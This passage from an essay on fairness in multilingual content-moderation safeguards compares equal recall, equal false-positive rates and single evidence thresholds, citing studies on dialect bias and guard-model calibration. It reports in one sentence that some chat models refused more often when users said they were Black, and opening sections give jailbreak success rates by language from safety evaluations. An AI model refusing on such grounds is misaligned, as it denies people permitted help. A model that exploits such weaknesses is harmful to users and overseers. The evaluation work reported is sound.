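*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its rules). Human annotators judged whether each answer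 was acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. English was usually slightly ahead, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of it. The gaps varied by type of harm:

- **Jailbreaking** was the weakest area, especially outside English. Japanese, Korean and Swahili each fell to about 50% acceptable answers with at least one model. In the Japanese team's own tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model the figures were 33% and 23%.
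- **Privacy** went the other way. English scored about 8% below the best other language with one model and about 14% below it with the other.
- **Intellectual property** had the strongest protections in most languages.

An average can hide such differences. The overall gap between French and English was only about 1%, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

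The exercise also showed that automated testing can easily overstate safety. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from each model, people found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second. The AI judge caught 41 and 11 of these. Across languages, the judge and the people disagreed most often because the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

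These results are only indicative. The tests date from February 2025 or earlier, used models that are now old, and mostly relied on a single run and few annotators. Some prompts were harmless, so the percentages are not strictly recall. Some answers also counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the reasons for such gaps. They gave 315 prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of closed models from five families. A configuration is a model with particular randomness settings. They ran each prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300.

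The analysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test-takers are models, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ converts the result into a probability. θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. The opposing terms are β, the difficulty of the prompt in English; γ, the added difficulty of the language as a whole; and τ, any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

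The failure rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

Failure to understand the question does not fully explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's safe answers, and after they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, though eight GPT configurations were new to this group and there were eight fewer from Grok.

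The 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models, because many are the same model at different settings. The first dataset also had faults, including a translation that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is no longer a harmful request. But the reversal in Grok is large and consistent. A developer that lowered Grok's thresholds in Bengali and Swahili on the usual assumption would be correcting the wrong languages.

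Low-resource languages still had more prompt-specific problems. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were markedly harder to handle safely than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages. The worst cases tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons.

### Equal failure

Equal recall does not specify how high recall should be. *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. It asked models to decide whether women's health cases, presented in matched English, French and Arabic versions, were routine or needed a doctor. Under-triage means calling a case routine when the patient should see a doctor, so the under-triage rate is a miss rate.

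Before fine-tuning, the model missed 63.2% of such cases in French and 63.8% in Arabic. After the researchers fine-tuned it on all three languages, it missed 99.4% in both French and Arabic, or about 173 of 174. Recall was equal in those two languages, at 0.6%. Recall in English was 28.9%, so a three-way comparison would have exposed the problem. Overall accuracy fell by only three or four points, because most cases were routine and the model now labeled nearly all of them routine.

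The cause was in the training labels. The researchers had used a keyword rule written for English answers to label which cases were serious. They had also run it on the French and Arabic translations, where it missed the relevant words and marked most cases as routine. When they took the labels from the English originals instead, under-triage fell to 57.2% in French, 55.8% in Arabic and 59.0% in English. These rates are nearly equal, but the model still missed more than half of the patients who needed a doctor. The reference labels also came from a keyword rule, and no clinician confirmed them, so these figures do not measure clinical safety. They do show that recall can be equal but too low to be useful, even after the cause of a gap is fixed.

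### The price, and a floor with a cap

Demanding high recall everywhere avoids this problem, but it can produce a great many false flags where harmful and harmless messages are hard to tell apart. In the earlier example, matching language A's 90% recall in language B meant wrongly flagging 23.6% of harmless messages. Those false flags would fall on B's own speakers, so equal recall may not benefit them. In a conflict, the posts lost could include evidence of abuses or warnings of an attack.

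The people BSR consulted in Myanmar might have accepted many more mistaken removals in return for better protection. But they were a small group, chosen with a focus on activists and others at high risk, and preferring safety to free expression does not mean agreeing to lose nearly a quarter of harmless posts.

A better version of the recall view combines a floor on recall with a cap on the false-positive rate. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of the same width, a safeguard can meet both only if the means of the two curves are at least

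z(R) + z(1 − F)

standard deviations apart, where R is the floor, F is the cap, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of cases below it. For a floor of 80% and a cap of 5%, the distance is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96.

Language A, with a distance of 3.61, easily meets both the 80% floor on recall and the 5% cap on false positives. Language B, with a distance of 2.0, can't meet both at once, because its recall is 64% at the cap and its false-positive rate is 12% at the floor. These limits are only illustrations, and a serious threat may justify a higher floor and a looser cap than an insult does. Setting both limits makes it clear that no threshold in B is acceptable, so the developer has to improve the model, pay for human review or hold back the product in that language.

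A milder intervention can also make a looser cap tolerable. In Myanmar, Warofka reported, Facebook began to limit the spread of violent or dehumanising comments, and of posts its software had marked as graphically violent, while reviewers looked at them. A wrongly flagged post then loses some readers for a while instead of being removed. This works only if there are enough reviewers, and Facebook had just increased its team of Myanmar-language reviewers to 99, for about 20 million users.

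Checking a recall floor is harder than setting one because testers need harmful messages in every language. If a safeguard caught 28 of the 31 hateful tweets in *HateDay*'s Kenyan sample, its measured recall would be 90%, but with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be from about 75% to 97%. The test therefore couldn't show whether the safeguard meets an 80% floor. Testers can collect more harmful examples or write their own, but these may be easier or harder to catch than the messages people actually send.

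## The case for equal false-positive rates

The case for equal false-positive rates is that people who have said nothing harmful should run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever language or dialect they write in. The case for equal recall assumes that someone whose harmless post is flagged can reword it and try again. But if a safeguard treats a dialect's everyday grammar and vocabulary as signs of harm, every message written in that dialect is more likely to be flagged, and its speakers can avoid the extra risk only by giving up the dialect.

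Another reason to equalize false-positive rates is that the operator is responsible for false positives. An operator that blocks a harmless message itself harms someone who did nothing wrong, whereas the person who wrote a threat is mainly to blame when a safeguard misses it.

False-positive rates are also easier to measure than recall, because harmless messages are plentiful. If a safeguard flags 100 messages in a random sample of 10,000 harmless ones, its actual false-positive rate is very probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. But people still have to decide which messages are harmless, and research on African American English has shown that they can get this badly wrong.

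### African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" one of 6%. Speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

They also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. The second wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity, since the first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. With a false-positive rate of 46.3%, accuracy that high is possible only if crowdworkers had labelled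 at least about 88% of the African American English tweets offensive.

Sap and colleagues doubted the labels and tested them with an experiment on 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, the first group answered yes 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1%, and the third 30.1%. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the same tweets got different labels depending on what the workers were told.

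Biased labels affect the criterion itself because they can hide wrongful flags. Suppose a dialect has 200 harmless messages, and annotators wrongly label 50 of them offensive. A classifier trained on these labels flags those 50 and 30 of the other 150. Its measured false-positive rate is 30 out of 150, or 20%, but its true rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

The annotators' own views affect the labels too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black content as toxic. They were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, as Sabadin and colleagues note in their review. Even correct labels might not be enough, because a model can still learn and amplify a chance association between dialect and abuse, according to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020).

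Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern across five datasets. They trained a classifier on each and ran it on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or with white Americans. One classifier marked 17% of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the second's. The first group's tweets were flagged more often in nine of the eleven comparisons, and in most cases a smaller gap remained among tweets that shared a particular keyword. These rates cover all tweets, however, so they would differ between the groups if offensive tweets really were more common in one of them. A false-positive rate avoids that problem, provided the labels are sound, because it covers only tweets labelled inoffensive.

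### An audit of image-generation filters

Another way to avoid relying on the labels is to write the same harmless message in two varieties and compare the results. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this for filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of five dialects, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts.

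The table shows results for two of the filters, NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, which the researchers ran at a threshold of 0.5.

| | NSFW-T: false-positive rate | NSFW-T: recall | OpenAI: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
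| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

With NSFW-T, a harmless prompt in Chicano English (a variety spoken in Mexican American communities) was nearly three times as likely to be flagged as its standard English version. Indian English made no real difference, and Jamaican English halved the risk of being flagged. Non-standard English therefore did not consistently raise the false-positive rate, and a single "dialect" threshold would have been wrong for several of the five dialects.

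OpenAI's service almost satisfied the criterion, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.25% in every variety. But it caught a smaller share of harmful content in dialect, especially in Jamaican and African American English. In a smaller test outside English, its recall fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, again with no significant change in false positives. Comparing false-positive rates would not have revealed either gap. A third filter, LatentGuard, had a higher false-positive rate in African American English (8.1% against 3.8%) but also caught a larger share of harmful content there. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open chat models refused more often when users said they were Black, and less often when requests were worded in African American English.

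Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until each was as far from the original as its dialect version was, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in a space. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point. A prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

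The typo control is less conclusive for the other two filters. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points, which is most of the 4.3-point rise for African American English. They also account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall that OpenAI's service lost in Jamaican English.

The translations are a bigger worry, since no native speakers wrote or checked them. The skateboard prompt gained the phrase "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", so the word "sick" may have mattered more than the grammar. The harmless Chicano prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two unrelated standard prompts from the same category. But CLIP may handle dialect poorly, and a second AI model's translations back into standard English kept the meaning well. Even so, the translation problems make the largest gap in the table one of the least certain.

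Kim and colleagues then retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of data. When the training data contained only standard English, false-positive rates in dialect differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. The gap fell to about 0.1 points when 1% of the prompts were in dialect, and it disappeared when all six varieties had equal shares. A plausible explanation is that without harmless dialect prompts, nothing in training stops the model from treating dialect words as signs of harm, and a few such prompts are enough to correct this.

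They consider balanced data impractical for dialects with little written text. Their own results are more encouraging, because 1% of the training set was only about 40 prompts. However, the retrained models were almost perfectly accurate, which suggests the test was easy. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the models may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

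Until someone retrains the filter, an operator could equalize the rates by setting a separate threshold for each dialect. If scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier examples, lowering NSFW-T's false-positive rate in African American English to 15.6% would leave recall at about 73%, slightly above the figure for standard English. But doing the same in Chicano English would cut recall from 76% to about 44%.

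### Commercial moderation services

People can also face a higher risk because of what they talk about. Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw with over five million English queries in 2024. They paid particular attention to three kinds of text:

- **Counter-speech** challenges hateful remarks, often by repeating their wording.
- **Reclaimed terms** are insults, such as "queer", that the people they once targeted now use for themselves.
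- **Implicit hate** relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language and contains no slurs.

The services tended to wrongly flag the first two and miss the third. On a set of mostly implicit hate, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. By contrast, when given 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of them, including at least 185 harmless ones.

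The researchers read 928 of the wrongful flags to find out what caused them. Depending on the service, counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the reasons they recorded, reclaimed terms up to 10%, and dialect 1% to 7%. Plain descriptions and neutral mentions of a group were far more common, at 22% to 53% combined. In a few cases, the researchers thought the text was hateful and the label was wrong.

OpenAI has since replaced the model behind these results, but they show a limit of setting a separate threshold for each language. Counter-speech is usually in the same language as the hate it responds to, so a threshold that allows the counter-speech will tend to allow the hate too.

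### Would a harmless speaker be better off in the other group?

Some philosophers reject the criterion. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, uses an example about grading to argue that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves.

A teacher gives each paper an A or a B. In one discussion group, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the other, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are equally reliable in both groups, with 80% of them correct. The first group gets 10 Bs, two of them wrong, so 10% of its papers that deserve an A get a B. The second group gets 20 Bs, four of them wrong, so 40% of its papers that deserve an A get a B.

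Filbert, a student in the second group, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as an A student in the first group. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the first group, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. A difference between the groups is grounds for a complaint of unfairness only if it gives someone a reason to prefer the other group. Equalizing the rates would mean raising grades in the second group or lowering them in the first just because of who else was in the class.

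Long also explains why the criterion seems attractive. If we knew which people were harmless and had to burden some of them anyway, a fair lottery would give each the same chance. But when we apply a safeguard, we don't know who is harmless. We have to weigh the risk of wrongly flagging someone against the risk of missing harm, and Long thinks fairness means making that trade-off consistently.

This is a good argument against treating every gap as an injustice, but it does little to justify the gaps in the dialect studies. The writer of the skateboard prompt has an obvious reason to prefer standard English, in which the prompt would have scored 0.05. Long would agree that this is unfair, because the argument assumes calibrated scores, and scores that overstate the risk in one dialect are not calibrated.

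Calibration does not always make the argument work either. In the earlier example with equal prevalence, acting at the same probability of harm in both languages gave false-positive rates of 1.0% in A and 2.6% in B. Harmless speakers of B have reason to wish they wrote in A, because the safeguard is better at recognising harmless messages there. Long accepts that people can complain when a procedure is less accurate than it needs to be. On that view, the gap is evidence of a fault in the model, and the remedy is to fix it.

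The case is harder when the language itself counts as evidence. Suppose a safeguard separates hateful from harmless tweets equally well in German and Indonesian, with the bell curves of language A. Hateful tweets are more common in German, so a calibrated system needs less evidence from the text to reach the same probability of hate. If it acts when that probability reaches 6.2% in both languages, its false-positive rate is 1.0% in German and about 0.4% in Indonesian. Some of the harmless German tweets it acts on would have passed if the equivalent had been written in Indonesian. Filbert's paper would get the same grade in either group, but these tweets are treated differently because of what other German speakers write. The equal false-positive criterion captures this complaint, which Long's example leaves out.

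Long accepts that a gap in false-positive rates can matter even where it is not unfair in itself. The harm from wrongful flags may grow faster than their number. A forum can probably survive losing one harmless comment in a hundred, but a small language community that loses one in four may stop using the forum. Long says such extra harm would justify a higher threshold for the group that suffers it.

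### Holding harmlessness fixed

Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, defend equalized odds, which includes equal false-positive rates. Their main example is a model that predicts whether Americans earn over $50,000. Among people who did earn that much, it correctly identified 68% of those aged 17 to 29 and 90% of those aged 29 to 37. Among people who earned less, it wrongly classified 2% of the younger group and 20% of the older group as earning over $50,000. After a correction, it identified 89% of the younger high earners and 88% of the older ones, and its false-positive rates were 3% for the younger group and 4% for the older group.

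The corrected model still predicted high earnings for 16% of the younger group and 59% of the older one. Souverain and Égré argue that fairness depends on comparing people with the same actual income, among whom age now makes almost no difference to the prediction. They say that being older would improve a young loan applicant's chances only if the applicant were also richer.

The equivalent question for a safeguard is whether a harmless message would have been less likely to be flagged in another language or dialect. This is a good reason to compare only harmless messages. But the argument does not refute Long, because Souverain and Égré mainly argue against a different rule, which would give every group the same share of positive predictions.

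They also limit their claim to labels that people can trust. Income is a matter of fact, they say, while labels such as "good risk" and "bad risk" involve judgment and may hide bias. The experiment by Sap and colleagues shows that "offensive" is clearly a judgment too. An operator who adopts equal false-positive rates therefore needs annotators who know the language or dialect well.

Harmless messages can also differ in almost every other way. If most are greetings in one language and political arguments in another, comparing the two languages' false-positive rates holds the label fixed but little else.

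### Birthday greetings

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook (2021) object in *Fairness On The Ground* that a group can lower its false-positive rate just by sending more harmless posts. They note that most posts are like "Happy birthday!", which no moderation system would remove, yet all of them count in the rate's denominator. They instead compare groups by the probability of harm at the threshold.

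Let q be the share of a group's harmless messages that a safeguard could plausibly mistake for harmful ones, and C the share of those that it flags. If it never flags the rest, the false-positive rate is

F = qC.

Suppose q is 10% in one language and 5% in another, and the safeguard flags 10% of the contestable messages in both. The false-positive rates are then 1% and 0.5%. To equalize them at 1%, the operator would have to flag 20% of contestable messages in the second language. A joke or an angry argument would then be twice as likely to be flagged in that language, only because its speakers send more greetings.

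Bakalar and colleagues add that people could exploit rules that require equal error rates. In their example, a platform has to keep miss rates equal across groups. Abusers from one group could then post a flood of obvious harassment that the safeguard easily catches. This would lower the group's miss rate, and the platform would have to become more lenient towards the group's other posts. If the rule covered false-positive rates instead, people could target a rival community by posting a flood of greetings in its language. This would lower the language's false-positive rate and push the operator to be stricter there.

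The objection is right about rates measured on ordinary traffic. In the commercial audit, OpenAI's false-positive rate depended heavily on the messages tested. It was 5.6% on the set of mostly implicit hate and 41.1% on a set of short posts with more explicit language. But easy messages can still reveal a problem when a safeguard is poor enough. The harmless prompts in the image-filter audit were adapted from captions of everyday photographs, and NSFW-T still flagged nearly 44% of them in Chicano English.

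A safeguard's false-positive rate on all harmless messages falls when people post more greetings, and it varies with how much of a language's harmless speech is contestable. Testers can avoid both problems by measuring the rate only on harmless contrast cases, which share words or topics with harmful messages. They could use the same mix in every variety, with fixed numbers of counter-speech posts, news reports about violence and friendly insults. The results would then show how often the safeguard wrongly flags contestable speech in each variety.

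Contrast cases can't be matched perfectly across languages, since a reclaimed insult in one may have no equivalent in another. People who speak the language or dialect also have to write and label the messages. The false-positive rate on contrast cases is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. If these cases make up 1% of harmless messages, wrongly flagging 40% of them affects only 0.4% of harmless messages.

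Finally, any test of false positives needs to be paired with a test of recall. A safeguard that can't process a language or dialect, like the word list that matched nothing in romanised Hindi, produces no false positives, but it also misses all the harmful content.

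## The case for one standard of evidence in every language

Supporters of a single standard think a safeguard should block a message once it reaches a certain probability of being harmful, and that this probability should be the same in Tamil, Burmese and English. Criminal courts likewise apply the same standard of proof whatever language the defendant speaks. If the evidence in some kinds of case tends to be weaker, juries convict fewer of those defendants, and few people would respond by lowering the standard for them. With the same threshold in every language, recall and false-positive rates will usually differ between languages, as we would expect from the impossibility results, and supporters accept that.

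Bakalar and colleagues adopted this standard as their baseline for checking Facebook's own models. Their argument starts from what each kind of mistake costs.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose an operator judges one missed harm to be as bad as c wrongful flags. The number c is the cost ratio. A message comes in with probability p of being harmful. If the safeguard blocks it, the chance of a wrongful flag is 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If the safeguard lets it through, the chance of a miss is p and the expected cost is cp. Blocking is the better choice when cp is greater than 1 − p, which means when

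p > 1 / (1 + c).

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the safeguard should act above 20%. For a spam filter, where a wrongful flag might be ten times as bad as a miss, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%. The formula doesn't depend on how common harm is in a language or how well the model processes it, so two languages with the same c should have the same threshold.

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who has to decide which patients should get chemotherapy. The patients fall into four groups, with a 10%, 16%, 25% or 50% chance of having cancer. Because an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the doctor treats the 25% and 50% groups. This misses two of the nine cancers among women (22%) and three of the seven among men (43%), because a larger share of the men with cancer are in the two untreated groups.

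The doctor could nearly equalize these rates by no longer treating women with a 25% risk, which would raise the miss rate for women to 44%. Six healthy women would avoid chemotherapy, but two more women would have untreated cancer. The total harm to women would rise from 19 to 21, and men would not benefit. Treating men with a 16% risk would cut their miss rate to 14% but raise their total harm from 18 to 20.

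### The two languages again

In the earlier example, the safeguard acted in language A at an implied threshold of 6.2%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 15. The table applies that ratio to language B, where 1% of messages are harmful, as in A, but the safeguard is worse at separating them from harmless ones. Costs are in wrongful flags per 100,000 messages. The last column gives the cost ratio at which each rule's threshold would minimize costs in B.

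| Rule for B | Wrongful flags | Missed harms | Total cost | Cost ratio implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal implied threshold | 2,590 | 476 | 9,800 | 15 |
| Equal false-positive rate | 990 | 628 | 10,500 | 7 |
| Equal precision | 220 | 802 | 12,300 | 2.4 |
| No safeguard | 0 | 1,000 | 15,100 | – |
| Equal recall | 23,400 | 100 | 24,900 | 174 |

The equal implied threshold necessarily comes first because it minimises this total, so the gaps between the rules are more informative than their ranking. Equal false-positive rates raise the total by only about 7%, so an operator with other reasons to prefer them loses little by this measure. Equal recall gives a much higher total than having no safeguard at all.

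Counting a missed harm as equal to 174 wrongful flags would not justify equal recall, because the same ratio would also require a lower threshold in A. That would raise A's recall from 90% to about 97.5%, and recall would again differ between the languages.

The main fairness argument, shown in the last column, is that setting equal false-positive rates means treating a missed harm in B as less than half as serious as one in A, although nobody has decided that it is. The same problem arises when only prevalence differs. In the comparison of German and Indonesian tweets, giving both languages the same recall and false-positive rate would mean treating a missed hateful tweet as equivalent to 15 wrongful flags in German and about 51 in Indonesian.

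The losses still differ when each language uses the threshold that minimises its own loss. The total in A is about 2,500, so speakers of B are nearly four times worse off even at their best threshold.

### Measuring the implied threshold

Many operators have never decided how many wrongful flags are as bad as one miss. They inherited a threshold, or picked one that seemed to work. Bakalar and colleagues therefore also work backwards from the threshold, p, to the ratio it implies, c = (1 − p)/p. An operator that acts on messages once the chance of harm reaches 25% is behaving as if a miss were as bad as three wrongful flags. Comparing this ratio across languages shows whether the operator is applying one standard.

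To find p, testers need to know what share of the messages right at the threshold are harmful. Hardly any messages score exactly 0.7, so testers have to label messages in a window around it, say from 0.6 to 0.8. A plain average over the window is usually too low because, when harm is rare, most of the messages are typically in the lower half. Suppose the probability of harm rises steadily from 30% at 0.6 to 70% at 0.8, so it is 50% at the threshold. If three-quarters of the messages are in the lower half of the window, the average is about 45%.

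Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line,

Y = β₀ + β₁(s − t),

where Y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one, s is the message's score and t is the threshold. Messages close to the threshold get the most weight, and the weight falls to zero at the edges of the window. The line's height at the threshold, β₀, is the estimate of the implied threshold. A statistically significant difference between two groups is a sign that the system weighs their errors differently.

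This takes many labels when the implied threshold is low. If 31 of 500 labelled messages near the threshold are harmful, the estimate is 6.2%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 8.7%. At 4.4%, a miss counts about 22 times as much as a false alarm, and at 8.7%, about 10 times. A test of that size would detect a safeguard that applies a completely different standard in Swahili, but it could easily overlook one that gives misses in Swahili two-thirds of the weight they get in English.

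Human reviewers give no scores, so for them Bakalar and colleagues infer the standard from error rates, using the same bell curves as the example with A and B. Imagine two review teams, each handling posts of which 10% break the rules. One wrongly removes 5% of acceptable posts and misses 20% of bad ones. The other wrongly removes 2% and misses 35%. The teams are about equally good at telling the posts apart, but the first acts as if a miss were as bad as 3.3 wrongful removals and the second as if it were as bad as 1.2. If the first team reads Arabic and the second reads English, Arabic speakers are facing a stricter standard. (The method breaks down if the posts don't fit two bell curves, for example because there is a separate cluster of truly ambiguous ones.)

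### When the costs differ

Equal thresholds are justified only if each kind of error does the same harm in every group. In the cancer example, if the disease were more aggressive in women, a missed case would be worse for them, and the doctor should treat them at a lower probability. Bakalar and colleagues think this would be right even though it would widen the gap in miss rates.

The case for one standard can accommodate the argument for high recall in Burmese. During a campaign of mass violence, failing to detect a call to attack people is worse than it would be elsewhere. If an operator decides that it is four times as bad in language B, the threshold there falls from 6.2% to 1.6%, recall rises from 52% to 77%, and the false-positive rate rises from 2.6% to 10.6%. The operator can state its reason for the change, others can dispute that reason, and the operator can reverse the change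 when the danger passes.

The harm that errors cause can also justify leniency. Long suggests that pretrial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which would support a higher threshold for detaining them. This justification depends on how harmful the errors are, and would hold whatever the groups' reoffending rates were.

It is less clear which harms should count. Long asks whether courts may detain irritating people more readily because fewer people would miss them. Operators face a similar temptation with languages that have few speakers, where a wrongful flag may bring fewer complaints and less bad press, but that is a poor reason to flag those speakers on weaker evidence.

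A deeper problem with adding up the harm from both kinds of error is that different people may bear them. A cancer patient bears both, so the threshold that minimises total harm is also the best one for the patient. On a social network, wrongful flags mostly hurt writers and misses mostly hurt readers. Bakalar and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to weigh these harms against each other, and that a company has to choose its priorities. Long adds that some errors may violate rights as well as doing harm, and that philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the risk of violating rights against the risk of harm. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be silenced without good evidence may reject a threshold of 6.2% in every language, since most of the borderline messages it blocks are harmless.

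### The same number can be a different standard

Using the same numerical threshold everywhere applies one standard of evidence only if the scores are calibrated in each language. In Long's example, a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 is in effect using a lower cut-off for Black defendants, just like a judge who has accurate scores and does so openly.

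Guard models are prone to this problem. Most calculate a probability by comparing the model's scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe" as its answer, a step that does not ensure the result matches the real frequency of harm. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine such models on twelve datasets and found them overconfident. For several models, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. Calibration also varied greatly with the material. For the first Llama Guard, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 points on one set of prompts and 68 on another. These models are old now, and the tests did not compare languages.

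In November 2026, Du and colleagues tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. Software acts directly on the probabilities these models produce, for instance by blocking a request or passing it to a person. All 25 were among the top 27 open-weight entries on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The questions came from 75 test sets that included harmful requests and toxic comments. To compare languages fairly, the researchers used 1,880 English questions and about 23,700 matching versions in the other languages.

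Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, ranging from 1.6 in Malay to 7.8 in Tamil. Confidence fell by only 1.8 points, so the models were more overconfident outside English. On the safety questions, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. Overconfidence grew most on safety questions in Swahili, by 11.6 points.

The threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90.0% in Tamil and an average of 92.6% across non-English languages. The models still accepted 80% of their Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English, so an operator tracking only the acceptance rate would have seen little sign of the lower accuracy.

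Miscalibration may not account for the whole drop from 95% to 90%. The accuracy of accepted answers is a kind of precision, which can differ between languages even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, as in the example with A and B. Comparing confidence with accuracy gives better evidence that the same score meant different things in different languages.

### Recalibrating each language

An operator can restore a common standard by adjusting the threshold or the scores separately for each language. Either adjustment requires human-labelled messages in that language.

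Du and colleagues first tried new thresholds. With 50 labelled questions per language, the accuracy of accepted answers averaged 93.7%. It rose to 94.7% with 200 questions and 94.9% with 500. However, the models could accept only 73% of their answers outside English, and 60% in Tamil. Poorer ranking explains some of this loss, but some comes from the target of equal accuracy among accepted answers, which usually requires a higher implied threshold in the weaker language, as equal precision did in B. An operator who wanted only one standard of evidence could therefore probably accept more than 60% of the Tamil answers.

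The other method, temperature scaling, corrects the scores themselves. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% for "harmful" and 10% for "harmless" become 75% and 25%. A T above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident, and a T below 1 does the reverse. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the T that makes the correct answers in a labelled sample as probable as possible.

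With 500 labelled questions per language, temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%, but 50 questions per language were too few to help. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected, so models that had been 2.7 points overconfident became 2.1 points underconfident. For the two models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, temperature scaling made calibration worse, even with the best possible temperature for each language.

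When a safeguard has only two possible answers, temperature scaling also can't correct a model that scores everything in a dialect too high. It moves every score towards 50% or every score away from it, and leaves a score of 50% unchanged. The developer needs a method that can also shift all the scores up or down.

Labelled samples are especially hard to get when no one is available to label them. Liu and colleagues found that another method, contextual calibration, helped guard models judge prompts without labelled data. It measures which answer a model favours when the input has no content, and corrects for that bias. But measuring this bias gives little evidence of whether the model understands Tamil.

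The most encouraging evidence on labelling comes from *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, in which Vangala and Vangala (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort news articles in 16 African languages by topic. They wanted at most 10% of articles in any language to get a wrong automatic label. To set the threshold, they used a labelled sample and the probability the classifier gave to each article's correct topic. With 99 articles, the threshold is the 90th-highest of those probabilities. The system then labels a new article only if exactly one topic's probability reaches the threshold, and people handle the other articles.

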